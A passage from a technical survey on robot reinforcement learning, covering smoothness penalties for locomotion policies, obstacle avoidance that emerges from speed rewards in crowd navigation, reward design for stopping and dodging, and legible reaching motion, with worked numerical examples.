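for every pair of observations $x$ and $y$. With $L=2$, a sensor error of 0.1 can change the command by at most 0.2. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) builds a limit into the network by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. Other methods encourage a low limit during training. *DAMP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk, penalises

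$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2\right],$$

which measures how quickly the probability of the chosen action changes with the state. As *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) points out, such work typically applies the same limit in every direction, although a robot may need to react strongly to a tilt and hardly at all to a flickering joint sensor.

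Xie and colleagues note a weakness in the probability penalty. For the usual bell-shaped distribution of actions it amounts to penalising $\lVert J^\top(a-\bar a)\rVert^2$, where $\bar a$ is the average action, so each sample tests the Jacobian in only one direction. They penalise all its entries at once:

$$L_{\text{Jac}}=\lVert J\rVert^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j}\right)^2.$$

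Calculating the penalty in an ordinary network makes each round of training about 1.5 times slower. The researchers therefore designed a Linear Policy Net, which reads the motion to be copied and outputs a matrix $K_t$. The command is $K_t s_t$ plus terms that do not depend on the state, so the Jacobian is $K_t$ and the penalty is quick to calculate. The table gives the share of command energy above 10 Hz, averaged over three training runs. The third motion is a table tennis footwork drill.

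| Method | Walking | Backflip | Footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 26.6% | 27.1% |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.01 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Reward penalty, weight 1 | 1.5% | not learned | 0.5% |
| Probability penalty | 9.5% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |

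The Jacobian penalty used the same weight for all three motions, which is its main advantage over a reward term that needs tuning for each. The probability penalty did badly, but it had the same weight as the Jacobian penalty and might have done better with a different one. Which policy is smoother depends on the measure here too. In walking, the Linear Policy Net had less high-frequency energy than the ordinary network with the same penalty, but slightly more jerk and larger changes between commands. The backflip shows a limit of the approach, because the body's state changes so quickly that even a policy with a small Jacobian may have to change its commands fast.

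### Choosing which states to compare

Several methods from 2026 return to comparing pairs of actions and choose the pairs more carefully. Kwak and Hwang object that the imaginary states in CAPS may be ones the robot never meets. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. An extra output of the network, $\pi_P$, learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the spatial penalty is

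$$L_S=\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi_P(s_{t-1})\rVert^2.$$

The policy thus moves towards the action it would take on average after that previous state. For smoothness over time, ASAP borrows a penalty from an earlier method called Grad-CAPS. If $d_t=a_{t+1}-a_t$ is the change from one command to the next, the penalty is

$$L_T=\left\lVert\frac{d_t-d_{t-1}}{\tanh(d_t+d_{t-1})+\varepsilon}\right\rVert^2.$$

A steady ramp of commands such as 1, 2, 3 gets no penalty, because the numerator is zero. For alternating commands such as 1, −1, 1, the numerator is 4 and the denominator is only the tiny constant $\varepsilon$, so the penalty is very large.

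Kwak and Hwang tested ASAP on six standard tasks against CAPS, Grad-CAPS and L2C2, a method that compares states near the path between one step and the next. With the common algorithm PPO, ASAP reduced the frequency score by 43% on average. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the score fell from 1.709 to 0.179 and the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. On Walker, which has two legs, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.345 and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. With a second algorithm, SAC, the average reduction was 28%.

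Kwak and Hwang compared ASAP only with plain PPO in a more realistic simulator. With ASAP, an arm reaching for a target ended up 0.62 cm away on average, compared with 0.90 cm with PPO, and its frequency score was 31% lower. When the arm had to lift a cube, ASAP reduced the score from 2.315 to 0.926 and hardly changed the average return, but returns varied about twice as much. Kwak and Hwang suspect that smoothing limited exploration in some training runs.

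Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, set out to repair L2C2, which had often failed to smooth anything. It compares the policy in state $s$ with the policy at

$$\tilde s=s+(s'-s)\,\epsilon,$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\epsilon$ holds a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each observation. They found three faults:

- L2C2 gave more weight to nearby points, but judged nearness by the largest number in $\epsilon$, ignoring its sign. With 100 observations, that number averages 0.99, so almost every point counted as distant. The new version rescales the distance.
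- It measured the difference between two action distributions on a scale that cannot exceed 1. When they differed a lot, the measure levelled off and gave training no direction. The replacement, Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps growing.
- It averaged the penalty over all samples, including those that were already smooth. The new version uses $T\ln\sum_i e^{w_i\ell_i/T}$, where $\ell_i$ is the difference between the policies for sample $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $T$ is the average penalty. This puts more emphasis on the worst samples.

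They compared the repaired method with no penalty, the probability penalty and two older forms of L2C2. They used two algorithms on three simulated tasks (a double pendulum, Hopper and a swimmer with 15 segments), with 20 training runs for each combination. The commands became smoother in all six combinations, and the return increased in every case except Hopper with one of the algorithms.

### What a penalty over time already does

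Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial penalty altogether. Their method, CATS, uses the squared change between successive actions and increases its weight steadily from zero to $\lambda$ over the $K$ steps of training:

$$L(k)=L_{\text{RL}}+\frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\,L_T,$$

where $k$ is the current step and $L_{\text{RL}}$ the algorithm's ordinary loss. The policy can first learn what earns reward and then learn to do it smoothly.

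A penalty over time might seem to leave the policy free to overreact to sensor noise, but Ahn and colleagues prove that it also limits differences between some states at the same moment. Let $u$ and $v$ be two states that can both lead to the next state $s'$. The penalty pulls the action in $u$ towards the action in $s'$ and does the same for $v$, so it also pulls the two towards each other. If $\bar\pi$ is the average action over the states that precede $s'$, then

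$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\pi(u)-\pi(s')\rVert^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\pi(u)-\pi(v)\rVert^2+\lVert\bar\pi-\pi(s')\rVert^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so averaging over all next states gives $L_S\le2L_T$, where $L_S$ is now the average squared difference between actions in states that share a next state. For example, suppose the actions 1 and 3 are equally common before $s'$, where the action is 2. The average squared change over time is then 1. Two independently drawn preceding actions match half the time and otherwise differ by 2, so their average squared difference is 2, which equals the upper bound.

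The proof covers only states that share a next state. Ahn and colleagues conjecture that nearby states often do, and measurements support this. In most settings, CATS reacted to small disturbances about as little as several methods with an explicit spatial penalty did.

They tested CATS on five tasks with PPO and SAC, using ten training runs per setting. CATS reduced the frequency score by 63% on average. The table shows three of the tasks with PPO, including Ant, a four-legged robot. Each cell gives the return, then the frequency score. LipsNet++ is a network that filters its inputs and penalises the Jacobian.

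| Method | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1,411; 1.464 | 2,658; 1.162 | 3,510; 1.682 |
| CAPS | 1,873; 1.222 | 2,440; 0.471 | 3,626; 0.505 |
| L2C2 (original) | 1,262; 1.515 | 2,704; 1.502 | 3,342; 1.744 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354; 1.180 | 3,309; 0.578 | 3,384; 0.626 |
| ASAP | 2,807; 1.111 | 2,780; 0.441 | 3,754; 0.490 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,297; 0.266 | 1,878; 0.543 | 2,344; 0.993 |
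| CATS | 2,973; 0.127 | 3,002; 0.222 | 4,071; 0.407 |

The gains in smoothness are clear, but the differences in return on Hopper and Walker are less certain because returns vary so much between training runs. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but took the other methods' settings from the ASAP project, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

For Ant with SAC, raising the weight gradually gave a return of 4,251, compared with 2,572 when the final weight was applied from the start, but the commands were less smooth (0.557 against 0.290, where lower is smoother). Under sensor noise, CATS had a higher return and a lower frequency score than the plain algorithms at every level tested on Hopper and Walker. However, CAPS was smoother than CATS at the higher noise levels on Walker with PPO, so its explicit spatial penalty may still be useful when sensors are poor.

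On the real arm, CATS kept the hand within 5 cm of the target in 16.7% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for plain PPO and 0% for CAPS. It kept the hand within 10 cm in 72.2% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for CAPS and 8.3% for PPO. Smoothing restored much of the performance lost to jitter, but the arm was still far less accurate than in simulation.

### Too little smoothing and too much

The one-dimensional task shows that no single setting suits every situation, because penalising reactions to noise also penalises reactions to real events. With $k=0.2$, the policy passes on only a fifth of any sensor noise, but if something knocks the robot 10 cm off target, it is still more than 1 cm away after ten steps. With $k=1$, the policy would correct the error in one step.

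The same conflict appears in larger systems. *Athena-WBC* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to follow recorded movements, reports that smoothness terms in the reward made the robots follow the movements less well. Removing the terms improved the success rate but raised the high-frequency share of the commands from 0.009 to 0.063. Adding CAPS and Grad-CAPS penalties to the loss then brought jitter almost back to its original level. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found that stronger smoothing steadily lowered the return on Ant, where the goal is to run as fast as possible.

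Smoothing doesn't always make a robot slow to react, though. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to follow velocity commands, keeping the smoothness terms already in its reward. With their penalty added, it followed ordinary commands about as accurately as before and used less energy. They then removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed. The robot trained without the penalty fell over, while the one trained with it kept its balance. This was a video demonstration, not a measured comparison, but it suggests that a moderate penalty can make a robot better able to stay balanced through sudden changes.

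Starting from a policy that already moves well may avoid some of the conflict. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the compressed internal signals of an existing robot policy, with no smoothness penalty or filter. In tests, this method succeeded in 98.7% of attempts, with a mean jerk of 19.7 m/s³. A strong CAPS penalty achieved slightly lower jerk, 19.2 m/s³, but only 73.3% success. The method's smoothness was emergent and probably came from the existing policy, because training could change the robot's movements only through signals that policy already used.

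## Simulated runners and robots in crowds: avoiding obstacles because they are in the way

Jitter persists through training because it reduces a policy's reward only slightly. Hitting an obstacle usually reduces the reward more, so a policy may learn to avoid obstacles even when its reward has no term for collisions.

### Rewarding speed on an obstacle course

In 2017, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained three simulated bodies to travel along obstacle courses. The planar walker had two legs and six motorised joints, and could not move sideways. The quadruped had four short legs and eight motorised joints, and the humanoid had 21. Each attempt used a newly generated course with hurdles, gaps, hills, walls to weave between, or platforms to jump onto or crouch under. The policy received the height of the terrain at many points around the body, so it could react to an obstacle before reaching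 it.

The humanoid's reward at each step was

$$r=\min(v_x,4)-0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05\,y^2-0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2+0.02,$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are its forward and sideways speeds in metres per second, $y$ is its distance from the centre of the track and $u$ is the effort in its joints. The constant at the end rewarded it for staying up, since an attempt ended when it fell. The other two bodies also earned most of their reward from forward speed, with small terms for posture and effort.

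These rewards don't mention collisions, but a collision still greatly reduces the reward. Leaving effort aside, a humanoid running down the centre of the track at 4 m/s earns 3.94 per step. If it runs into a wall and stops, it earns 0.02. If it passes the wall 2 m off centre at the same forward speed, it earns about 3.74, nearly as much as if there were no wall.

The planar walker learned to jump over hurdles almost as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. It crouched even though its reward penalised moving the torso away from a height of 1.2 above the feet. Crouching by 0.5 reduced the reward no more than slowing down by 0.05 m/s did, and stopping at a platform reduced it far more. The quadruped learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk around.

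The choice of terrain mattered too. A policy can learn to clear a hurdle only after clearing one by chance, which rarely happens if the hurdles are tall. Heess and colleagues trained one planar walker on courses where the hurdles gradually became taller and another on courses that mixed tall and low ones. The walker trained on gradually taller hurdles improved faster on both easy and hard test courses. They also compared policies trained on hurdles with policies trained on flat ground by varying friction, slope, joint strength and surface roughness without giving the policies any information about the changes. Training on hurdles helped noticeably in some of these tests. The comparison used representative policies, so it is better evidence of a tendency than of the size of the effect.

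Apart from the small penalty for effort, the reward had no term for which way the humanoid faced or what its arms did. Some of the resulting gaits were odd, and they varied between training runs with identical settings. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017), in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, acknowledge that movements learned from scratch often don't look human. Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017), in *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, trained a more complex humanoid to run forwards. Starting from random poses, it learned to skip sideways. With the same objective but starting poses taken from recordings of people, it learned a more natural, though still awkward, gait.

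### When a bump is cheaper than a detour

A policy rewarded for speed avoids an obstacle only if hitting it would take longer than going around it:

$$t_{\text{contact}}>t_{\text{detour}}.$$

The harm done to the obstacle appears on neither side.

Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s tries only to minimise its travel time, and something is in its path. It can go around by drifting half a metre sideways over 2 m and returning over the next 2 m. This path is 4.12 m long instead of 4 m, which adds 0.12 seconds. Bumping into a heavy chair would halve the robot's speed for a second and add 0.5 seconds. Pushing through an empty basket would slow it by a tenth for half a second and add 0.05 seconds. Driving at a person who steps aside would add no time. The robot will therefore go around the chair, push the basket out of the way and drive straight at the person.

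A contact penalty equivalent to more than 0.07 seconds makes the robot avoid the basket. It does not make the robot go around a person who always steps aside, because no contact occurs. If the person sometimes fails to move and the penalty is equivalent to 5 seconds, driving straight ahead still scores better as long as the person steps aside more than about 97.5% of the time.

In *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to cross cluttered rooms, with rewards for progress and arrival and a penalty for each step in contact with an object. With the penalty set to zero, TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, avoided sofas and tables, which it couldn't move, and pushed lighter things aside. With a penalty of 0.1 it also avoided baskets, and with a penalty of 1 it avoided even cups. Fetch, a larger robot, could move small tables and sofas,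 so it learned to push more of the furniture. The avoidance that emerged without a penalty depended on the robot's strength, which is a poor guide to what people want protected.

With the small penalty, Fetch disturbed the room less than with no penalty, and its paths were almost as efficient. At the highest penalty, robots took long detours and sometimes failed to reach the goal because an object blocked the way.

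### People who step aside

Researchers who train robots for crowds often make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians, who avoid only one another. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) explains that if the pedestrians reacted too much to the robot, it would learn to head straight for its goal and get too close to them. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) does the same with 20 pedestrians, for much the same reason.

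The precaution of training among people who ignore the robot seems to work. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) compared policies trained this way with policies trained among people who avoided the robot. Those trained among people who avoided the robot rarely collided with such people but did badly when people didn't react. Those trained among people who ignored it had few collisions in either crowd. Surprisingly, even among people who avoided the robot, they collided less often than the policies trained in that setting.

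### Following the crowd

A planner can show emergent behaviour among pedestrians too. Zhi, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Navigation in Crowds by Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Future Movements*, describe one called SPAN, which predicts where people will walk over the next four seconds and chooses the robot's speed and turning rate to minimise

$$\lVert \hat x(T)-g\rVert+\frac{\kappa}{\tau}.$$

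The first term is the distance that will remain to the goal $g$ after the four seconds. In the second term, $\tau$ is the time until the robot would collide with something, and the weight $\kappa$ is 100. SPAN repeats the calculation ten times a second.

The robot is designed to avoid collisions, but its cost has no term for following anyone. It still moved in behind people who were walking its way and followed them through the crowd. The second term explains why. In one example, the robot moves at 1 m/s towards someone 4 m away, and they touch when their centres are 0.8 m apart. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, a collision is 1.6 seconds away and the term is 62.5. If the person is standing still, the term is 31.25. If the person is walking away at 1 m/s, they never collide and the term is zero, so the cost is lowest in the space behind that person.

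In a crowded simulation with 24 pedestrians, SPAN reached the goal in 25.9 seconds without a collision. A planner based on random trees took 36.8 seconds and spent 1.1 seconds in collision, while a controller that didn't anticipate took 43.5 seconds and spent 0.4 seconds in collision. Zhi and colleagues also tested all three on recordings of real pedestrians, who could not react to the robot. SPAN took 21.7 seconds, again without a collision. The other two were faster, at about 19 seconds, but each spent more than 3 seconds in collision.

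However, the cost does not set a comfortable following distance. Someone walking ahead of the robot at the same speed adds nothing to the cost, whether the gap is 3 m or 10 cm. Uncertainty about the person's next steps adds some margin, because SPAN counts a collision once its estimated probability exceeds 25%, but nobody chose that margin to prevent tailgating.

### Which side to pass on

A robot that expects no help from pedestrians can also be too cautious. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it may freeze in a dense crowd because people's predicted paths seem to block every way forward. They instead trained with self-play, in which every simulated agent follows the policy being trained and helps avoid collisions.

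They started from an earlier policy, CADRL, trained to reach its goal quickly without collisions. Its reward did not specify a side for passing, but when two agents had to swap places, both kept to the right. Two identical agents meeting head-on are in the same situation, so they make the same turn. The agents pass safely whether that turn is right or left, and either habit is faster than hesitating, so training can settle on either.

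The designers could not control which side the agents kept to. That depended largely on the network's initial weights and the random situations used in training, but it could also depend on things people would ignore. For example, agents of different sizes and speeds tended to keep left.

Chen and colleagues argue that it's hard to specify when and how sharply people turn to avoid each other, but easy to say what counts as a violation. To make agents keep right, they added a small penalty whenever an oncoming agent was 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to the right. They used similar zones for crossing and overtaking, and mirrored the zones to teach left-handed rules. The table shows the share of two-agent encounters that followed right-handed rules (which include overtaking on the left) and the average delay compared with going straight to the goal.

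| Policy | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 63% | 62% | 57% | 0.25 s |
| New network, no side penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| New network, left-handed penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| New network, right-handed penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

Without the penalty, the new network mixed two sets of customs, keeping right when passing but also tending to overtake on the right. With the penalty, agents followed the chosen rules most of the time and arrived a few hundredths of a second later. They still broke the rules when following them required too long a detour. In encounters among four agents, those using the right-handed policy followed its rules less often, in 70% to 88% of cases.

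The zones didn't have to be exact. Shrinking them by 30% lengthened training from 700 to 1,250 episodes but had little effect on the final policy, since well-behaved agents stay out of the zones anyway. Larger zones could make training unstable. The penalty alone was not always enough, because agents rarely discover the opposite way of passing by trial and error. Some policies still used the wrong side after 2,000 episodes, until Chen and colleagues mirrored some of the training trajectories.

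This remedy suits a case where efficient avoidance already offers two good solutions and the designer only has to favour one. It would probably be harder to use for a norm that takes more time to follow, such as not cutting through a group of friends. Chen and colleagues leave groups to future work.

In a test, the right-handed policy drove a real vehicle to ten random goals in a university building at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace, while roughly ten people a minute came within 2 m of it. The safety driver walking behind never had to intervene. The pedestrians were ordinary passers-by who could step aside, so the test is weak evidence of how the vehicle would cope with people who didn't notice it.

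### Rewards for stopping and dodging

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, do specify what the robot should do: stop when someone is close in front of it. If the nearest person in a 90-degree sector ahead is at a distance $d$ of less than 1.5 m, they define the urgency as

$$u=\frac{1.5-d}{1.5}.$$

At each step the robot earns $0.1u$ if it has almost stopped, and otherwise loses $0.1u$ times its speed. The reward also depends on who is to blame for a collision. The robot loses 50 for driving into a person in that sector, but only 3.5 if it had nearly stopped or if the person was outside the sector.

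Rewarding a robot for waiting can encourage it to wait just to collect the reward. At 0.75 m from a person, the robot receives a reward of 0.05 per step for having stopped and a time penalty of 0.02. If the person is also standing still, the robot gains a net 0.03 per step by staying where it is. The rewards for progress and for reaching the goal, and a penalty for running out of time, give it a reason to move on.

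Rewarding a robot for dodging creates a similar problem. In *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet to dodge fast-moving objects. Evasion starts when an object is within 3 m and moving at more than 0.5 m/s relative to the robot, which includes many objects that would miss. The robot gets a reward of 5 for clearing a real threat by more than 15 cm and a penalty of 10 if it doesn't. The reward doesn't prescribe a manoeuvre, and the robot learned to lunge forwards on its wheels and jump sideways on its legs.

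With only those two terms, the robot should dodge almost everything, and it might leap away from anyone who walked past. Let $p$ be the probability that an object is a real threat, and suppose that dodging always works. The expected reward is $5p$ for dodging and $-10p$ for staying put, so dodging is better even if $p$ is one in a thousand.

Zhao and colleagues therefore included harmless objects in training and added a penalty of $0.1\lVert v\rVert^2$ for evading them, where $v$ is the commanded velocity. If the robot dodges at 2 m/s and pays this for ten steps, a needless dodge costs 4. Dodging is then worthwhile only if

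$$5p-4(1-p)>-10p,$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 21%. At 1 m/s the cost is 1 and the threshold drops to about 6%, so the penalty discourages big leaps much more than small flinches. Too large a penalty would make the robot stand still in front of real threats, a dilemma familiar from false alarms in automatic braking.

It is unclear how much the penalty helps. Only 5% of the training obstacles were harmless, and Zhao and colleagues retrained the robot without the whole task reward but did not test removing this penalty alone. In simulation, the robot avoided 93% of threats when it had one to two seconds to react, but only 29% when it had less than a second. The real robot succeeded in 71% of 75 trials with thrown boxes, sticks and kicks, and moved 1.2 m on average. Its reward measures clearance from one object at a time, so a dodge that avoided a box but hit a bystander would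 still count as a success.

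## Legible reaching: readable motion from teamwork, and from a formula

A robot that hits a sofa loses time, so a policy rewarded for speed learns to go around it. The same reward usually doesn't favour readable motion, because the robot loses no time when a person nearby can't tell where it is heading. It does favour readable motion when the robot's job isn't finished until the person has worked out what it is doing.

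### Pressing matching buttons

Stulp, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*, and Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, gave a robot and a person a joint task. Baxter, a two-armed robot, reached for a coloured button and pressed it. The person watched the arm, tried to predict which button it would press, and had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident. Training rewarded the pair for finishing quickly and correctly.

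As training went on, people predicted the robot's goal earlier, and the pairs finished the task faster and more reliably. Stulp and colleagues found this in two experiments, and Busch and colleagues worked with thirty people. Busch's doctoral thesis, *Optimization techniques for an ergonomic human-robot interaction* (2018), reports that people in several user studies predicted the robot's intention substantially sooner and misread it less often.

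Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, list the terms that Busch and colleagues used. Written as a cost to minimise, they are

$$J=T_{\text{guess}}+T+\beta w+\varepsilon\int_0^T\lVert\text{jerk}\rVert\,dt,$$

where $T_{\text{guess}}$ is the time until the person guesses, $T$ is the duration of the robot's movement, and $w$ is 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The constants $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ set the weights of mistakes and jerk.

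Hoang Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the learning method of the 2015 experiments, which they also adopted themselves. It generates each reach with a dynamic movement primitive,

$$\tau\ddot y=\alpha\big(\kappa(g-y)-\dot y\big)+f.$$

The first part acts like a damped spring that pulls the hand from its position $y$ to the button at $g$. The second part, $f$, is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps that bends the path on the way. Because $f$ fades to zero with time, the hand arrives at the button whatever the weights are. The training program performs one reach with each of several slightly different sets of weights and calculates the cost of each reach from the person's reaction. It then shifts the weights towards the sets with lower costs and repeats the process. It uses only these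 costs, so it doesn't need a model of the person.

### How the person's delay becomes the robot's

Stulp and colleagues describe legibility as arising automatically when a robot and a person have to finish a task together. It is debatable whether this legibility is emergent in the sense used so far, because two terms of the cost $J$ measure how early and how correctly one observer infers the goal. No term refers to the shape of the path, but these two terms still measure legibility, using a person's inferences instead of a formula. The smoothness is plainly intentional, since $J$ also has a term for jerk.

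A purer version would count only the time until both buttons are pressed. Suppose a person needs one second to press a button after learning its colour, and the robot can make one of three reaches.

| Reach | Robot presses | Person knows the colour | Both buttons down | Guess time plus duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Small swing outwards | 3.2 s | 1.0 s | 3.2 s | 4.2 s |
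| Large swing outwards | 3.4 s | 0.5 s | 3.4 s | 3.9 s |

The straight reach is fastest for the robot, but the pair has to wait for the person. With the small swing, the robot takes 0.2 seconds longer but the pair finishes 0.3 seconds sooner. Minimising joint time alone would therefore produce a legible reach but would not favour the large swing, because by then the person is no longer delaying the pair. The cost $J$ favours the large swing because it counts the guess separately.

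Without a person in training, the robot has only its own duration and jerk to minimise, and the straight reach does this best. The same happens if a program presses the second button after a fixed delay, or if the person already knows the colour, because the arm's motion then has no effect on when the guess comes. A policy trained alone in simulation can still turn out legible, as the arm of Zhou and colleagues mostly did by their rough measure, but its training would not correct it if it didn't.

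A person who practises with one robot for a long time might also learn a private code. If the arm happened to twitch before every reach for the red button, the person could respond to the twitch, and the cost being optimised would fall even though the motion would mean nothing to a newcomer. Busch and colleagues tested the trained motions on other people and found that motion optimised for one person was also more legible to others, so most of what the robot learned can't have been a private code. According to Hoang Dinh and colleagues, someone new to an already trained robot predicts better from the start and needs less time to adapt.

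Busch and colleagues also found that the choice of policy representation influenced how legible the motion was to people in general, probably because the representation determines which variations the robot tries. A small random change to a path described by hand positions bends the path of the hand. The same kind of change to a path described by joint angles also moves the elbow, and the hand may swing in an arc that only some observers find informative. Because a person has to watch every attempt, the robot can't make enough attempts in training for the initial choice of representation to stop mattering.

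Hoang Dinh and colleagues extended the approach to people and robots who reach into the same space. Their program predicts where the person's hand will go, and a simulated force pushes the robot's arm away from it. The cost again includes the person's response time and the jerk in the robot's joints. Avoiding the person is thus built into the controller, while the rest of the motion adapts to the person's reactions. They tested the method with people, in virtual reality and with a real arm. *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories* also explores ways to feed an observer's reactions into training.

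### A formula for what the observer infers

A formula can replace the person if it predicts what they would infer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, built one on a finding from psychology, that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. They measure inefficiency with a cost for the whole trajectory $\xi$,

$$C[\xi]=\frac12\int\lVert\xi'(t)\rVert^2dt,$$

which adds up the squared speed. For a given duration, the cheapest trajectory is a straight line at constant speed. An observer who knows the goal expects each trajectory with a probability proportional to $e^{-C[\xi]}$, and this quantity is the predictability score.

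An observer who doesn't know the goal reasons in the other direction, from the motion to the goal. Suppose the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. For each possible goal $G$, let $V_G(Q)$ be the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. The observer's belief in $G$ is

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})=\frac1Z\,\frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G),$$

where $P(G)$ is the belief before the movement starts and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator covers the cost so far plus the cheapest way to finish, and the denominator covers the cheapest way to have done the whole reach. A goal is credible if the motion so far would have been an efficient start towards it.

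The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when $Z$ rescales the beliefs. This leaves

$$P(G\mid\xi_{S\to Q})\propto\exp\big(V_G(S)-V_G(Q)\big)\,P(G),$$

which depends only on how much cheaper each goal has become to reach. However wasteful the path has been, the observer in the model still believes in one of the listed goals.

The legibility score averages the belief in the true goal $G_R$ over the movement,

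$$\text{Legibility}[\xi]=\frac{\int P(G_R\mid\xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt},$$

with $f(t)=T-t$, where $T$ is the total time. The early part of the reach gets the most weight because that is when the observer has most to gain from knowing the goal.

### Two cups, with numbers

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 15 cm to the left of centre and the other 15 cm to the right. The robot has to fetch the right-hand one. Distances are in units of 10 cm and the reach takes one unit of time. To keep the calculation simple, let $V_G$ be half the squared distance to the cup, and let the observer start with no preference. When the hand is $x$ units to the right of centre, the difference between the two values of $V_G$ is

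$$\tfrac12\big[(x+1.5)^2-(x-1.5)^2\big]=3x,$$

so the belief in the right-hand cup is $1/(1+e^{-3x})$. How far forward the hand has moved makes no difference.

The hand moves forward at a constant speed, and its sideways position is $x(t)=1.5t+4b\,t(1-t)$. If $b$ is zero, the path is straight. Otherwise, the hand swings out to the right and is $b$ units off the straight line halfway through. The cost of the trajectory is $9.125+\tfrac83b^2$.

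| Swing at halfway | Belief after a tenth of the time | Belief after a quarter | Legibility score | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 75% | 0.77 | 9.1 |
| 10 cm | 82% | 97% | 0.91 | 11.8 |
| 20 cm | 93% | over 99% | 0.95 | 19.8 |
| 1 m | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.99 | 275.8 |

A swing of 10 cm removes most of the observer's doubt in the first quarter of the reach. But to someone who already knows the goal, that swing is only 7% as probable as the straight path, and a 20 cm swing is about 43,000 times less probable than the straight path. Dragan and colleagues found this conflict between legibility and predictability in their experiments. In the model, the conflict arises because the straight path to the right-hand cup is also a fairly efficient start towards the left-hand one.

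How much the robot needs to exaggerate depends on where the goals are. If the cups were 60 cm apart, a straight reach would bring the belief to 99% after a quarter of the time, and a swing would waste effort. If they were 15 cm apart, the same reach would bring it to only 57%. Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser likewise produced larger swings when the goals were closer together. For a third goal between the two, the most legible path was straight, since any swing would have pointed to one of its neighbours.

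Optimising legibility can also bring a robot closer to obstacles. An observer expects a robot to keep clear of them, so Dragan and Srinivasa added to $C$ a penalty for being close to one. In their example, the legible path still passed much closer to the obstacle than the predictable path did, because moving that way distinguished the right-hand goal from the other one. The penalty describes what the observer expects, and the optimiser gains legibility by departing from expectations. A robot that needs a certain clearance would therefore need it as a separate requirement. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated these scenes with several goals and obstacles but did not show them to viewers.

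### When a higher score stops helping

The motion in the last row of the table is an absurd way to fetch a cup, yet it has the highest score. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals and the cost above, the score increases whenever any point between the start and the end of the path moves in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one. The slope gets smaller with distance but never reaches zero at a finite distance. An optimiser that follows it therefore keeps pushing the hand further out without ever finding a best path, and the motion can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

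The fault lies in the observer model. A person who sees an arm swing a metre past the cup may decide that the robot is broken or has some other goal. The formula cannot represent that conclusion, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals and the cost so far cancels out. Adding a "something else" option with its own fixed probability would stop the cost from cancelling, but the designer would then have to know how readily people reach that conclusion.

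Dragan and Srinivasa chose a simpler remedy, a limit on unpredictability,

$$C[\xi]\le\beta.$$

(This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight in the button experiments.) Their optimiser starts from the most predictable trajectory and makes small changes that raise the legibility score. When the cost reaches the limit, it removes from each change the part that would raise the cost further, so the trajectory slides along the boundary. At that point it is in effect climbing

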